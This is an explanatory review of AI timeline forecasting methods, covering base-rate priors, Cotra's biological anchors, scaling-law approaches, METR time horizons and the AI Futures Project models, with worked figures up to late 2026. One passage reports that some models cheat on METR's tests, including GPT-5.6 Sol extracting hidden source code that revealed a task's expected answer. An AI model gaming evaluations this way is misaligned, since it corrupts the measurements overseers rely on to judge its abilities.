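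A Pareto distribution fitted to the same eras gives a median wait of about 175 doublings, or 3,500 years. Two data points are too few to decide between this and the exponential version, which the model's author preferred partly because that many doublings may be physically impossible.

The model also relies on its author's judgement that AI has a 65% chance of causing the next transition if one comes within about a century. No other technology in view seemed as likely to cause it. The author didn't go higher because the cause may be something nobody has noticed, just as few people in 1400 could have guessed that industry would transform the economy.

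David Roodman's growth model describes economic history as one accelerating process instead of a series of eras. The usual explanation for this acceleration is that a larger population produces more ideas, which allow the economy to support a still larger population. Davidson lists Roodman's work among models that predict much faster growth this century. The main difficulty is that American output per person has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. Defenders of accelerating growth answer that falling birth rates broke the cycle and that AI could restart it by doing the work of extra people. Fitting different curves to the same economic history can therefore produce forecasts that range from a wait of centuries to an acceleration within decades.

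### The case for and against base rates

Supporters value these models because they would give the same answer whether people who work on AI were excited or gloomy. Such moods can spread through the information cascades that Qureshi described. Some forecasters try to limit this influence on their own judgements. In the discussion of *Broad Timelines*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one describes publishing probabilities that mostly leave out other people's views. Giving those views more weight would make this person's forecast wider and its median later.

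Opinions about AI could still have influenced Davidson's model, because he sometimes adjusted his inputs when the resulting forecast seemed unreasonable to him. The model also isn't fully independent of Cotra's work, since he used projections of computing costs from Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy. The choice of comparable cases is also disputable. Reviewers suggested comparing AI with ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, which people pursued for centuries without success. Davidson proposed testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but he left this for future work.

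Critics also object to treating research as a series of identical trials. One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an illustrated guide to Davidson's report, called the prior useless, arguing that the idea of a clear-cut first trial makes no sense, let alone giving it a probability that bears on all later ones. Davidson has a good answer to part of this objection. If one starts with the chance of success over a longer period, such as 10% in the first 20 years, how one divides that period into trials hardly matters.

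The other part is harder to answer, because a failure in 1957 is weak evidence about the chances in 2027. Davidson tested a version in which AGI requires several separate achievements, which makes early success very unlikely. He kept the chance of success in the first century the same, so the probability removed from the early years moved to later ones. The probability for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. This suggests that assuming identical trials doesn't distort the result much, as long as one knows nothing about which achievements remain.

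The assumptions also produce the long tails. With *f* = 1/300, AGI has a 20% chance of taking more than 1,200 years of effort. If each failure counts for twice as much, which Davidson also considers reasonable, this rises to 33%. The framework can't represent a belief that AGI will almost certainly arrive by some date, even if there is good evidence for that belief.

### What base rates can add in December 2026

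If the six years since 2020 count as six more failures, *n* becomes 70 and *m* becomes 10, and the calendar-year forecast for 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.6%. It would have fallen by the same amount if AI had not improved in those years. Davidson's combined estimate likewise falls from 8.0% to 4.6% if AGI has not arrived by 2025.

The version based on compute accounts for faster investment, but only by counting more trials. Its lower projection of $100 million for the largest training run in 2036 already looks far too low, since Sarma and colleagues discuss runs costing $10 billion or more. Faster growth has opposing effects on the forecast, because past increases in compute that did not produce AGI count as failed trials, while future increases add more chances of success.

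Davidson says that his framework is less useful when people can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving, or when success would have clear precursors. In 2021 it was reasonable to doubt that AI met either condition, but there is now much more to measure. For example, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding until the speed-up reaches the level expected of an Automated Coder. That trend may not continue, and automating coding is not the same as reaching AGI, but the trend is direct evidence about progress that forecasters should use.

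A base rate can help show how strong the evidence for a higher probability needs to be. A 4.6% chance of AGI by 2036 means odds of about 1 to 21. To raise this to 50%, the evidence must be about 21 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Three independent findings, each three times as likely if AGI arrives by then, would be more than enough, because together they multiply the odds by 27. But findings about AI are rarely independent. Better results in coding and in science may both come from larger training runs, so their effects can't simply be multiplied.

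The phase-transition model requires weaker evidence. A likelihood ratio of about six would be enough to lower its median to two doublings, or roughly 40 years. Its author thought that progress in AI fell far short of this, but made that judgement before Epoch AI published its review in January 2023, and much of the relevant evidence has appeared since.

New evidence should also change the whole curve. In Davidson's central estimate, if AGI has not arrived by 2036, there is an 87% chance that it will not arrive by 2100 either. If a forecaster raised the probability of AGI by 2036 to 50% and scaled down the rest of the curve without changing its shape, there would be a 43% chance of AGI after 2100 or never, but only 7% between 2036 and 2100. That is hard to believe, because evidence that makes AGI plausible by 2036 should also make it plausible in the 2040s. Davidson's long tail is more relevant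 if current methods stall and researchers have to wait for new ideas.

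## Models based on the computing power needed

Forecasters using these inside-view models estimate the training compute that TAI would need, instead of counting past failures. They then project how much compute a developer will be able to afford, and the forecast date is when that amount reaches the requirement. The idea predates modern AI. According to the AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's operations per second in 1988 and predicted AGI by 2010, then moved the date to 2040 in 1999. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method around 2000 and predicted the late 2020s.

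Those forecasts concerned the computing power needed to run a machine like a brain, but training one takes far more. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to estimate how much more, and her model became the most influential timeline model of its time.

### Six estimates from biology

Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", meaning a model that would amount to TAI if many copies of it were running. In a guide to Cotra's report, Epoch AI calls the answer a soft upper limit on the date of TAI. Training one enormous model is a brute-force approach, and researchers might find a cheaper method first.

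The first half of the model estimates the compute needed with 2020 algorithms. The human brain is the one known example of general intelligence, so Cotra used it as a guide. It isn't obvious what should count as the compute that "trained" the brain, so she worked out six answers, which she called anchors.

The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation one brain does from birth to age 32. Cotra's central estimate is that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP, only about three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Cotra thought this far too low, because engineered systems are usually much less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because some company would probably have built TAI already if so little compute were enough. After adjustment, the median for this anchor is 10²⁸ FLOP.

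The evolution anchor is an estimate of all the computation nervous systems have done since the first neurons appeared. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm. The median estimate is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The other four anchors use the brain as a guide to how much computation the finished model performs, and then work out how much data it would take to train such a model. The formula is:

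Training FLOP = *F* × *H* × (*K* × *P*^α)

*F* is the compute the model uses per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra set *F* at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times the figure for the brain, to allow for the model's cruder design. *H* is the effective horizon, explained below. The term in brackets is the amount of data that training requires, measured in horizons. It grows with *P*, the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), at a rate set by *K* and α, which Cotra estimated from theory and experiments.

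To estimate *P*, Cotra looked at existing networks, which typically use 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per input. Matching the pace of human speech and reflexes would require processing roughly 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model with *F* = 10¹⁶ would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra settled on about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

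The genome anchor uses the same *F* but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, which is under a billion. It treats training as a search like evolution's, but far more efficient.

The effective horizon is the amount of data, measured in subjective time, that it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once. Cotra also considered a model that answers customer service calls. One might have to wait several minutes for the end of a call to see whether it went well, but much of what the model has to learn, such as grammatical English and sensible replies to the last remark, shows up sooner. TAI may also need abilities that natural selection could improve only once per generation, in which case the horizon might be years. Cotra found everything from a second to several years plausible and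 called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She therefore split the neural-network anchor into three:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Compute of one brain up to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short | Horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Parameters equal to bytes in the genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium | Horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
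| Neural network, long | Horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Compute of all nervous systems in history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that TAI needs much more compute than any of the anchors suggest. Each anchor has a wide distribution around its median. In its review of forecasts, Epoch AI gives the full range as from 10²⁴ FLOP, at the low end of the lifetime anchor, to 10⁵² FLOP, at the high end of the evolution anchor.

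### From a requirement to a year

The second half of the model projects three trends, including spending on the largest training run. Cotra assumed that this run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that the cost would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She based the limit on the Manhattan and Apollo projects, which suggest that a government could spend about 0.75% of GDP a year for four years. She raised this to 1% a year for five years, because TAI would be worth more than those projects, and assumed that the final run would use a fifth of the five-year total.

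Cotra assumes that the price of computing halves every two and a half years, until hardware is about a million times cheaper. She also assumes that better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two to three years, again up to a limit. The OpenAI image-recognition study that Davidson also used found a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress because researchers can't directly measure, and so can't directly reduce, the compute needed to train a system that nobody has built.

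The medium-horizon anchor shows how the two halves fit together. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of its range is about 3 × 10⁴ subjective seconds, or nine hours. The median requirement then implies about 10¹⁴ horizons' worth of data:

10¹⁶ × (3 × 10⁴) × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP

The spreadsheet that accompanies the report puts hardware at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is too little by a factor of 75 million. If algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years from 2025, the gap closes like this:

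| | 2025 | 2035 | 2042 | 2047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion | $32 billion | $360 billion | $470 billion |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| FLOP affordable | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 2 × 10³¹ | 8 × 10³¹ |
| FLOP required | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 × 10³³ | 3 × 10³² | 7 × 10³¹ |

Spending reaches 1% of American GDP during 2042 and then grows with the economy at 3% a year. The training run becomes affordable by 2047. That date becomes 2045 if algorithmic progress halves the computing power needed every two years, and 2049 if halving takes three years. The same calculation gives about 2039 for the short horizon and 2057 for the long one.

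Combining all the anchors and their uncertainty gives the median of 2052 in Epoch AI's table, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for the early years, because it leaves out bottlenecks such as regulation, and too low for the later ones, because researchers would probably have found other routes to TAI by then.

### Scaling laws instead of brains

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the Direct Approach, a forecasting model based on scaling laws rather than on comparisons with the human brain. Scaling laws are regular relationships between the compute used to train a language model and how well it predicts text.

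Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains the method as a game. A judge who knows how a human scientist and a language model each tend to write receives a text by one of them. The longer the judge has to read before being 90% sure which one wrote it, the better the model imitates the scientist. If the judge is still less than 90% sure after reading a whole scientific paper, Barnett and Besiroglu consider the model as good at science as the human. They chose science because they thought automating it was the most likely way for software alone to transform the world.

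A scaling law can predict how much an ideal judge would have to read. Each token (a word or part of a word) provides a little evidence, whose average strength is the gap *g* between the model's prediction error and the lowest possible error. Moving from even odds to 90% certainty requires a likelihood ratio of 9, so the judge needs about ln 9 / *g* tokens. If *g* is 0.001, this is about 2,200 tokens, or a few pages.

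Under DeepMind's 2022 scaling law, which is based on more than 400 trained language models, ten times as much compute reduces the gap *g* by only about 30%. A developer would therefore need roughly three million times as much compute to fool the judge for ten times as long.

Human judges need more text than an ideal judge to detect an imitation, so Barnett and Besiroglu added a slowdown factor. If an ideal judge could spot a chess program after 25 moves and a person would need 250, the factor is 10. A larger factor makes the test easier to pass and lowers the compute requirement, while requiring the imitation to last for several papers would raise the requirement. Nobody has measured the slowdown factor, and the right length of text is a matter of opinion. Convergence Analysis found the forecast fairly sensitive to both, since a tenfold change in either changes the compute requirement by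 a factor of three million.

Barnett and Besiroglu then ruled out amounts of compute that developers had already used without producing TAI. They projected spending, hardware and algorithmic progress, starting from a 2.5-fold yearly improvement in computer vision algorithms. The model gives a 10% chance of TAI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100. Epoch AI later found inconsistencies in the data behind DeepMind's scaling law, and correcting them makes the dates earlier.

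The computing requirement is meant as an upper limit, since an AI could do excellent science without writing like a scientist. This depends on the scaling law holding, and the model extends a law measured on internet text to scientific papers and to far larger training runs. The Direct Approach replaces a guess about the horizon based on biology with a guess about how long an imitation has to last.

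### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation would avoid training. The model in Epoch AI's review estimates a separate date for each of four requirements: enough computing power, a project that can pay for it, scanners with sufficient resolution, and enough neuroscience to turn a scan into a working simulation. Emulation becomes possible only once all four are met.

This rule makes the date much later than the dates for the individual ingredients. If each of the four ingredients has an 80% chance of being ready by 2060, and they are independent, the chance that all four are ready by then is 0.8⁴, or 41%. The model treats them as independent, which probably exaggerates the delay, because better scanners would also speed up neuroscience. The ingredient dates also rely heavily on the author's judgement. Epoch AI suggests treating the result as a rough upper limit on the date of TAI in case machine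 learning stalls, although slow progress in machine learning might slow emulation too.

### Feeding automation back into research

Cotra's growth rates stay the same however useful AI becomes. But AI that can do half of a researcher's work should already speed up research. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy extends the biological anchors model to include this effect.

Davidson divides the economy into tasks, weighted by their value in 2020, and assumes that AI can take over more of them as effective compute grows. In his central estimate, getting from 1% to 20% of tasks takes a hundredfold increase, and getting from 20% to 100% takes a further ten-thousandfold. AI that takes over research tasks improves chips and algorithms faster, and its growing usefulness attracts investment. Both increase effective compute, which allows AI to take over more tasks. At 2.5-fold growth a year,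 roughly the model's starting rate, a ten-thousandfold increase would take ten years, but this feedback reduces the median to three years. Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that Davidson's changes moved the median for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

GATE, a model Epoch AI published in 2025, connects this loop to the wider economy. In a review for Epoch AI, Greenblatt thought GATE improved on earlier models mainly in how it handles money. In the model, AI earns revenue by automating work, investors put that revenue into more chip factories, and those chips make more automation possible. The AI Futures Project points out that both GATE and Davidson's model get their compute requirement from the same method as biological anchors. They therefore better describe how fast AI approaches that requirement, but any doubts about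 the requirement still apply.

### Objections to the brain comparison

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of AI, rejected the anchors entirely. He saw no reason why the compute used by brains or by evolution should predict what AI needs, since AI works so differently from both. He also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. It would be hard to describe the change from 1900, when nobody could build an aeroplane, to 1920, when many people could, as a steady improvement in the efficiency of earlier machines.

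Holden Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism concerns assumptions the report does not make. Cotra claimed only that one could estimate when a giant version of a 2020 model would become affordable, not that TAI would come from one. This defence is reasonable, but it limits how the forecast can be used. If a better method might appear at any time, the model mainly indicates how late TAI could be, and its median shouldn't serve as a best guess.

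The evolution anchor has attracted particular ridicule because it depends heavily on worms. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. Critics respond that a method that produces the worm estimate shouldn't be trusted for the middle estimates either. The worked example suggests that such errors change the forecast less than one might expect. The long-horizon anchor requires 100,000 times as much compute as the short-horizon one, but its date is only 18 years later because affordable compute grows exponentially.

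The same exponential growth makes the model very sensitive to its growth rates. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that, despite its detail, the forecast depended on one or two trends, mainly the falling price of hardware. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research objected that Cotra had given hardware prices and algorithmic progress fixed values instead of ranges, which made the forecast overconfident. His own version, from 2022, had a median of 2036. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put estimates from the superforecasters in the 2022 existential risk tournament into Cotra's model, which also changed the result substantially. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent groups test models like these as rigorously as climate and economic models.

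### What the 2020 assumptions got wrong

The largest error was in the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed, in effect, that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, while the Epoch AI data that Alexander uses show their efficiency tripling each year. Over five years, the assumed rate would cut the computing power needed for training by a factor of about 4, and the observed rate would cut it by a factor of 243.

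Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main evidence was the OpenAI study, whose benchmark was an image classifier from 2012. Alexander explains that later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, because researchers have already made the simplest improvements on the easy ones. Cotra's decision to assume slower progress than the study had found made the error worse, but it wasn't the main cause, because even the study's rate, a halving of the computing power needed every 16 months, is only a 1.7-fold improvement a year.

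| Growth per year | Cotra's assumption after 2025 | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Compute in the largest run | 1.9× | 3.6× |
| Effective compute | About 2.5× | 10.7× |

Alexander's essay gives 3.6-fold as the growth in effective compute that the earlier forecasters expected. This appears to be a mistake, since the essay gives the same figure for the actual growth of physical compute. The assumptions in Cotra's spreadsheet multiply to about 2.5-fold growth, the same rate as in Davidson's original model.

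Alexander considers Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts of spending and hardware prices fairly accurate so far. But Cotra expected spending to grow rapidly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards, and there is little sign of a slowdown. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run would grow only 1.4-fold a year, though the companies' totals cover much more than their largest runs and so can't be compared directly with her figures.

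Cotra also left out the length of training runs. Epoch AI finds that runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. This growth can't continue past around 2027, when runs would reach about nine months, because longer runs are uneconomic. Developers could then compensate by using more chips at once.

Using the observed rates in the medium-horizon example brings the date forward by about 17 years. Algorithmic progress between 2020 and 2025 reduces the requirement from 3 × 10³⁴ to about 1.2 × 10³² FLOP. A billion-dollar training run in 2025 falls short of that by a factor of about 300,000, and growth of 10.7-fold a year closes the gap in 2030. The short-horizon anchor becomes affordable around 2028.

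Alexander also cites John Crox, who updated Davidson's model in 2025 and likewise arrived at about 2030. Epoch AI's growth figures, to which Alexander attributes this result, account for only part of the change. On their own, they moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest came from reducing the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Crox justified this reduction by estimating that AI could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks in late 2024, a figure he admitted was hard to support with data. The 2030 date therefore depends partly on a judgement about what current systems can do, which the original model was meant to avoid.

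Both versions of the 2030 date also assume that fast growth continues. In the worked example, the largest run's compute has to grow about 900-fold in five years. If hardware improves at the rate Cotra assumed and runs stop getting longer, the largest run in 2030 would cost about $200 billion, close to the model's limit of 1% of GDP. If physical compute only doubles each year while algorithms keep improving threefold, the date becomes 2032. If algorithmic progress also slows to 1.5-fold a year, it becomes 2036.

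Alexander wrote in February 2026 that he had seen no change large enough to count as the new method Yudkowsky predicted. The nearest candidate was the arrival in 2024 of models that use extra compute to reason before answering, and some of Alexander's critics think this was exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky also argued more generally that TAI would come well before 2050, either because deep learning worked quickly or because something replaced it. This broader prediction now looks more accurate than Cotra's median.

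There is less evidence about which anchor is right. Alexander argues that the short horizon is already ruled out because AI can complete tasks that take people hours and still isn't AGI. But the length of task a model can complete is different from the effective horizon in Cotra's formula, since a model might learn to do a day's work from feedback on steps that take seconds.

The lifetime anchor has been tested more directly. At the observed rate of algorithmic progress, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 was equivalent to one of about 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This exceeds the anchor's median estimate of the computing power needed for TAI, but TAI did not arrive. Weight should therefore move from the lifetime anchor to the higher ones, which makes the forecast slightly later. If growth continues, training runs will reach the medians of the short- and medium-horizon anchors by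 about 2030, allowing the same test of those anchors.

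## Models based on measured capabilities and automated AI research

Since 2025, many forecasters have extended trends in measured AI capabilities instead of estimating how much compute TAI needs, which nobody can measure until someone has built it. The most widely used measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and assesses their risks.

### How METR measures time horizons

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Most tests of AI are too hard for old systems or too easy for new ones, which makes systems released years apart difficult to compare. Measuring systems by the length of the tasks they can complete puts them all on one scale.

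METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, on which the logarithm of the odds of success falls by the same amount each time the task length doubles:

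ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β × log₂(*h* / *t*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *p* is the chance of success, *h* is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the odds of success are even) and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the odds are 4 to 1.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that draws on METR's data file, lists a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Raising the odds of success from even to 4 to 1 therefore takes about two and a half halvings of task length, and each halving multiplies the odds by about 1.75. Extending the same curve gives a 99% horizon of three and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more short tasks to measure them and a few faulty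 tasks could distort the result. Still, the calculation shows that a model with a 17-hour 50% horizon is far from reliably doing 17 hours of work.

The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the AI spends on them, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. Tasks that take people the same time can also differ a lot in difficulty for AI. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

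### From a horizon to a date

To turn a horizon into a forecast, one needs the current horizon, the time it takes to double and the horizon that the milestone requires:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

Suppose the milestone is 80% success on tasks that take a working month, or 167 hours. That is 54 times Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours, or about 5.75 doublings. Counting from April 2026, those doublings would take 40 months at seven months each, until August 2029, or 23 months at four months each, until March 2028.

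The choice of doubling time depends on which period one thinks is the best guide to the future. When METR (2026) released a revised set of tasks in January, called Time Horizon 1.1, it estimated doubling times for three periods:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Wait for a working month, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 37 months |
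| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 25 months |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 months |

METR rounds the 196 days up to seven months. Its latest fit for models since 2023 gives 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days, so the four-month example is close to the current trend.

The revision also shows how much the trend depends on the choice of tasks. When METR re-tested some of the same models on the new set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes made progress since 2023 look about 20% faster. The longest tasks are the weakest part of the set, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 that should take a person eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

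Uncertainty about the starting point matters less. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is plausibly anywhere from 1.6 to 6.7 hours. With a four-month doubling time, the wait would be 27 months from the low end of that range and 19 months from the high end.

A more serious problem is that METR can no longer measure the best models well. Its last logged update to its public list, on 8 May 2026, added Mythos Preview and a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. Some models also cheat, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In June, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

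Sol's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. The lowest and highest differ by about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the current trend. Anyone extrapolating horizons in December 2026 is therefore using measurements from the spring and assuming that the trend has continued since.

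### The AI 2027 model and its curve

A simple extrapolation also assumes that whatever drives progress will keep growing at the same rate. The timelines model behind *AI 2027* was an early attempt to relax this assumption. It forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder (SC), a somewhat more demanding milestone than AC. An SC codes as productively as an AI company would if all its programmers matched the best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies each.

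The simpler of the model's two versions extended METR's trend to the horizon an SC would need, and let AI speed up research along the way. Growth could be exponential, with a constant doubling time, or superexponential, with each doubling quicker than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time. Starting again from 3.1 hours, the two curves compare like this:

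| Horizon to reach | Doublings | Wait, constant doubling time | Wait, shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 5.75 | 23 months | 18 months |
| One working year | 9.3 | 37 months | 25 months |
| 1,000 working years | 19.3 | 77 months | 35 months |
| Infinite | Infinite | Never | 40 months |

Successive doublings take 4, 3.6, 3.24, … months, so their total can't exceed 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, however many there are.

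This drew the most criticism, because such a curve produces an early date almost regardless of what AI can do now. If the current horizon were 3.1 minutes instead of 3.1 hours, the curve would still reach infinity in 40 months. It would reach a working year in 32 months instead of 25, a delay of seven months, compared with two years on the exponential curve. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed rate at which doubling times shrink, for which there was little evidence. METR had found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity at a finite date.

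The AI Futures Project has a reasonable argument for some kind of superexponential curve. AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has no finite horizon, so if such AI ever arrives, the trend must bend upwards first. But we can't tell from this argument when the bend would begin, and data from 2025 wouldn't show a bend that starts in 2028.

The group later concluded that the model also had other large errors. With every parameter at its median and superexponential growth, it had given January 2027 for an SC. The replacement model, with the same settings, gave December 2031. About two of the five extra years came from reducing how much AI would speed up research before the milestone. The old model had assumed that if AI doubled the pace of software research, the pace would stay doubled, even though improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A bug had also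 exaggerated how much AI systems between today's and an SC would speed up research. Assuming slower growth in compute and staff added about a year, and including the computing power needed to run experiments, which the old model had left out, added about another. Updated parameters, mostly for the horizon trend, added the last year.

### Three stages of automation

The replacement, released in December 2025 as the AI Futures Model, simulates a leading AI company. Human researchers, AI systems and computing power for experiments produce more efficient software, and software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute. Time horizons grow with effective compute rather than simply with time, so their growth slows if investment slows and accelerates if AI speeds up research. The group runs the simulation many times with parameters drawn from ranges to produce a probability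 curve.

In the first stage, AI takes over coding. The forecaster chooses the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and the simulation calculates when effective compute will be high enough to reach it. Choosing the horizon is difficult because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. In December, Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of about three working years.

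The second stage runs from AC to SAR, as AI acquires research taste. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but computing power still limits how many it can run, so it gains a lot from choosing better ones. The length of this stage depends on how good AI's taste already is when coding becomes automatic, how fast it improves and how scarce computing power is.

The third stage begins once AI has replaced human researchers. AI with better taste finds improvements faster, and those improvements produce AI with still better taste. This loop speeds up if taste improves faster than good ideas become scarce, and slows down if it improves more slowly. The group describes the balance by a ratio *b*, the time each doubling of research speed takes divided by the time the previous one took. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 17 months with *b* = 0.7 but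 45 months with *b* = 1.2.

In the AI 2027 model, *b* was about 0.7. In the new model, the median is 1.2 when taste is the only thing improving, and *b* is below 1 in 38% of simulations, so the loop could speed up or slow down. In practice, more computing power and further automation of coding also speed up this stage. With Lifland's parameters, the model gives a 26% chance of getting from AC to artificial superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at virtually everything) within a year, and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI that automates chip production and the rest of the economy.

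Not all of this detail is essential. In February 2026 Kwa published a version with only eight parameters, which METR's *Notes* list as predicting 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. Its structure is based on the AI Futures Model, so it tests whether the details matter but doesn't provide independent support for the date.

### The forecasts from December 2025 to November 2026

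The group has revised its forecasts three times since December, with a different milestone in the headline of the last revision. These are medians, except for Halstead's row:

| Published | Forecaster | Milestone | Model output | Adjusted view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | SC | December 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | AC | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | AC | Late 2029 | Late 2029 |
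| April 2026 | Lifland | AC | — | Mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | — | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | AC | — | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | AC | 70% by January 2030 | 60% by January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Lifland | SAR | — | 2027 |

Lifland has consistently put his own dates later than the model's, and the AI 2027 model's record suggests he was right to. In December, Kokotajlo's intuition favoured earlier dates than the model's. He found it hard to believe that AC was more than five years off, but he kept the model's median and widened the range on both sides.

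*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gives several reasons for the April revision. METR's new tasks showed a faster trend, and the latest models had kept up with it. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an AC needs, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. If the horizon doubled every four months from Mythos Preview's level, it would reach one working year in May 2029, so a median of mid-2028 requires the doubling time to shorten.

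This dependence on two disputed choices, the required horizon and the shape of the curve, led the group to add other methods in August. Its favourite was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the group extrapolates the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's central guesses were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20 for AC:

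5 months × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

That gives about May 2028. The full model makes the doublings get shorter as AC approaches, which brings the date forward.

The required uplift is easier to guess than the required time horizon, but current uplift is harder to measure. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. A METR experiment had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 adds a year to the calculation. Better experiments are becoming harder to run. METR (2026) reported in February that many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once, so timing individual tasks no longer shows how much they get done.

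The group's other new method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. Kokotajlo found that all three methods gave him nearly the same date for AC, which made him more confident. The agreement is some evidence for that date, but he chose the parameters for all three methods, and the group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed its existing views.

In November the group moved its forecasts much earlier. Lifland, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said his median for SAR had moved from about 2030 to 2027. All the forecasters thought that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028.

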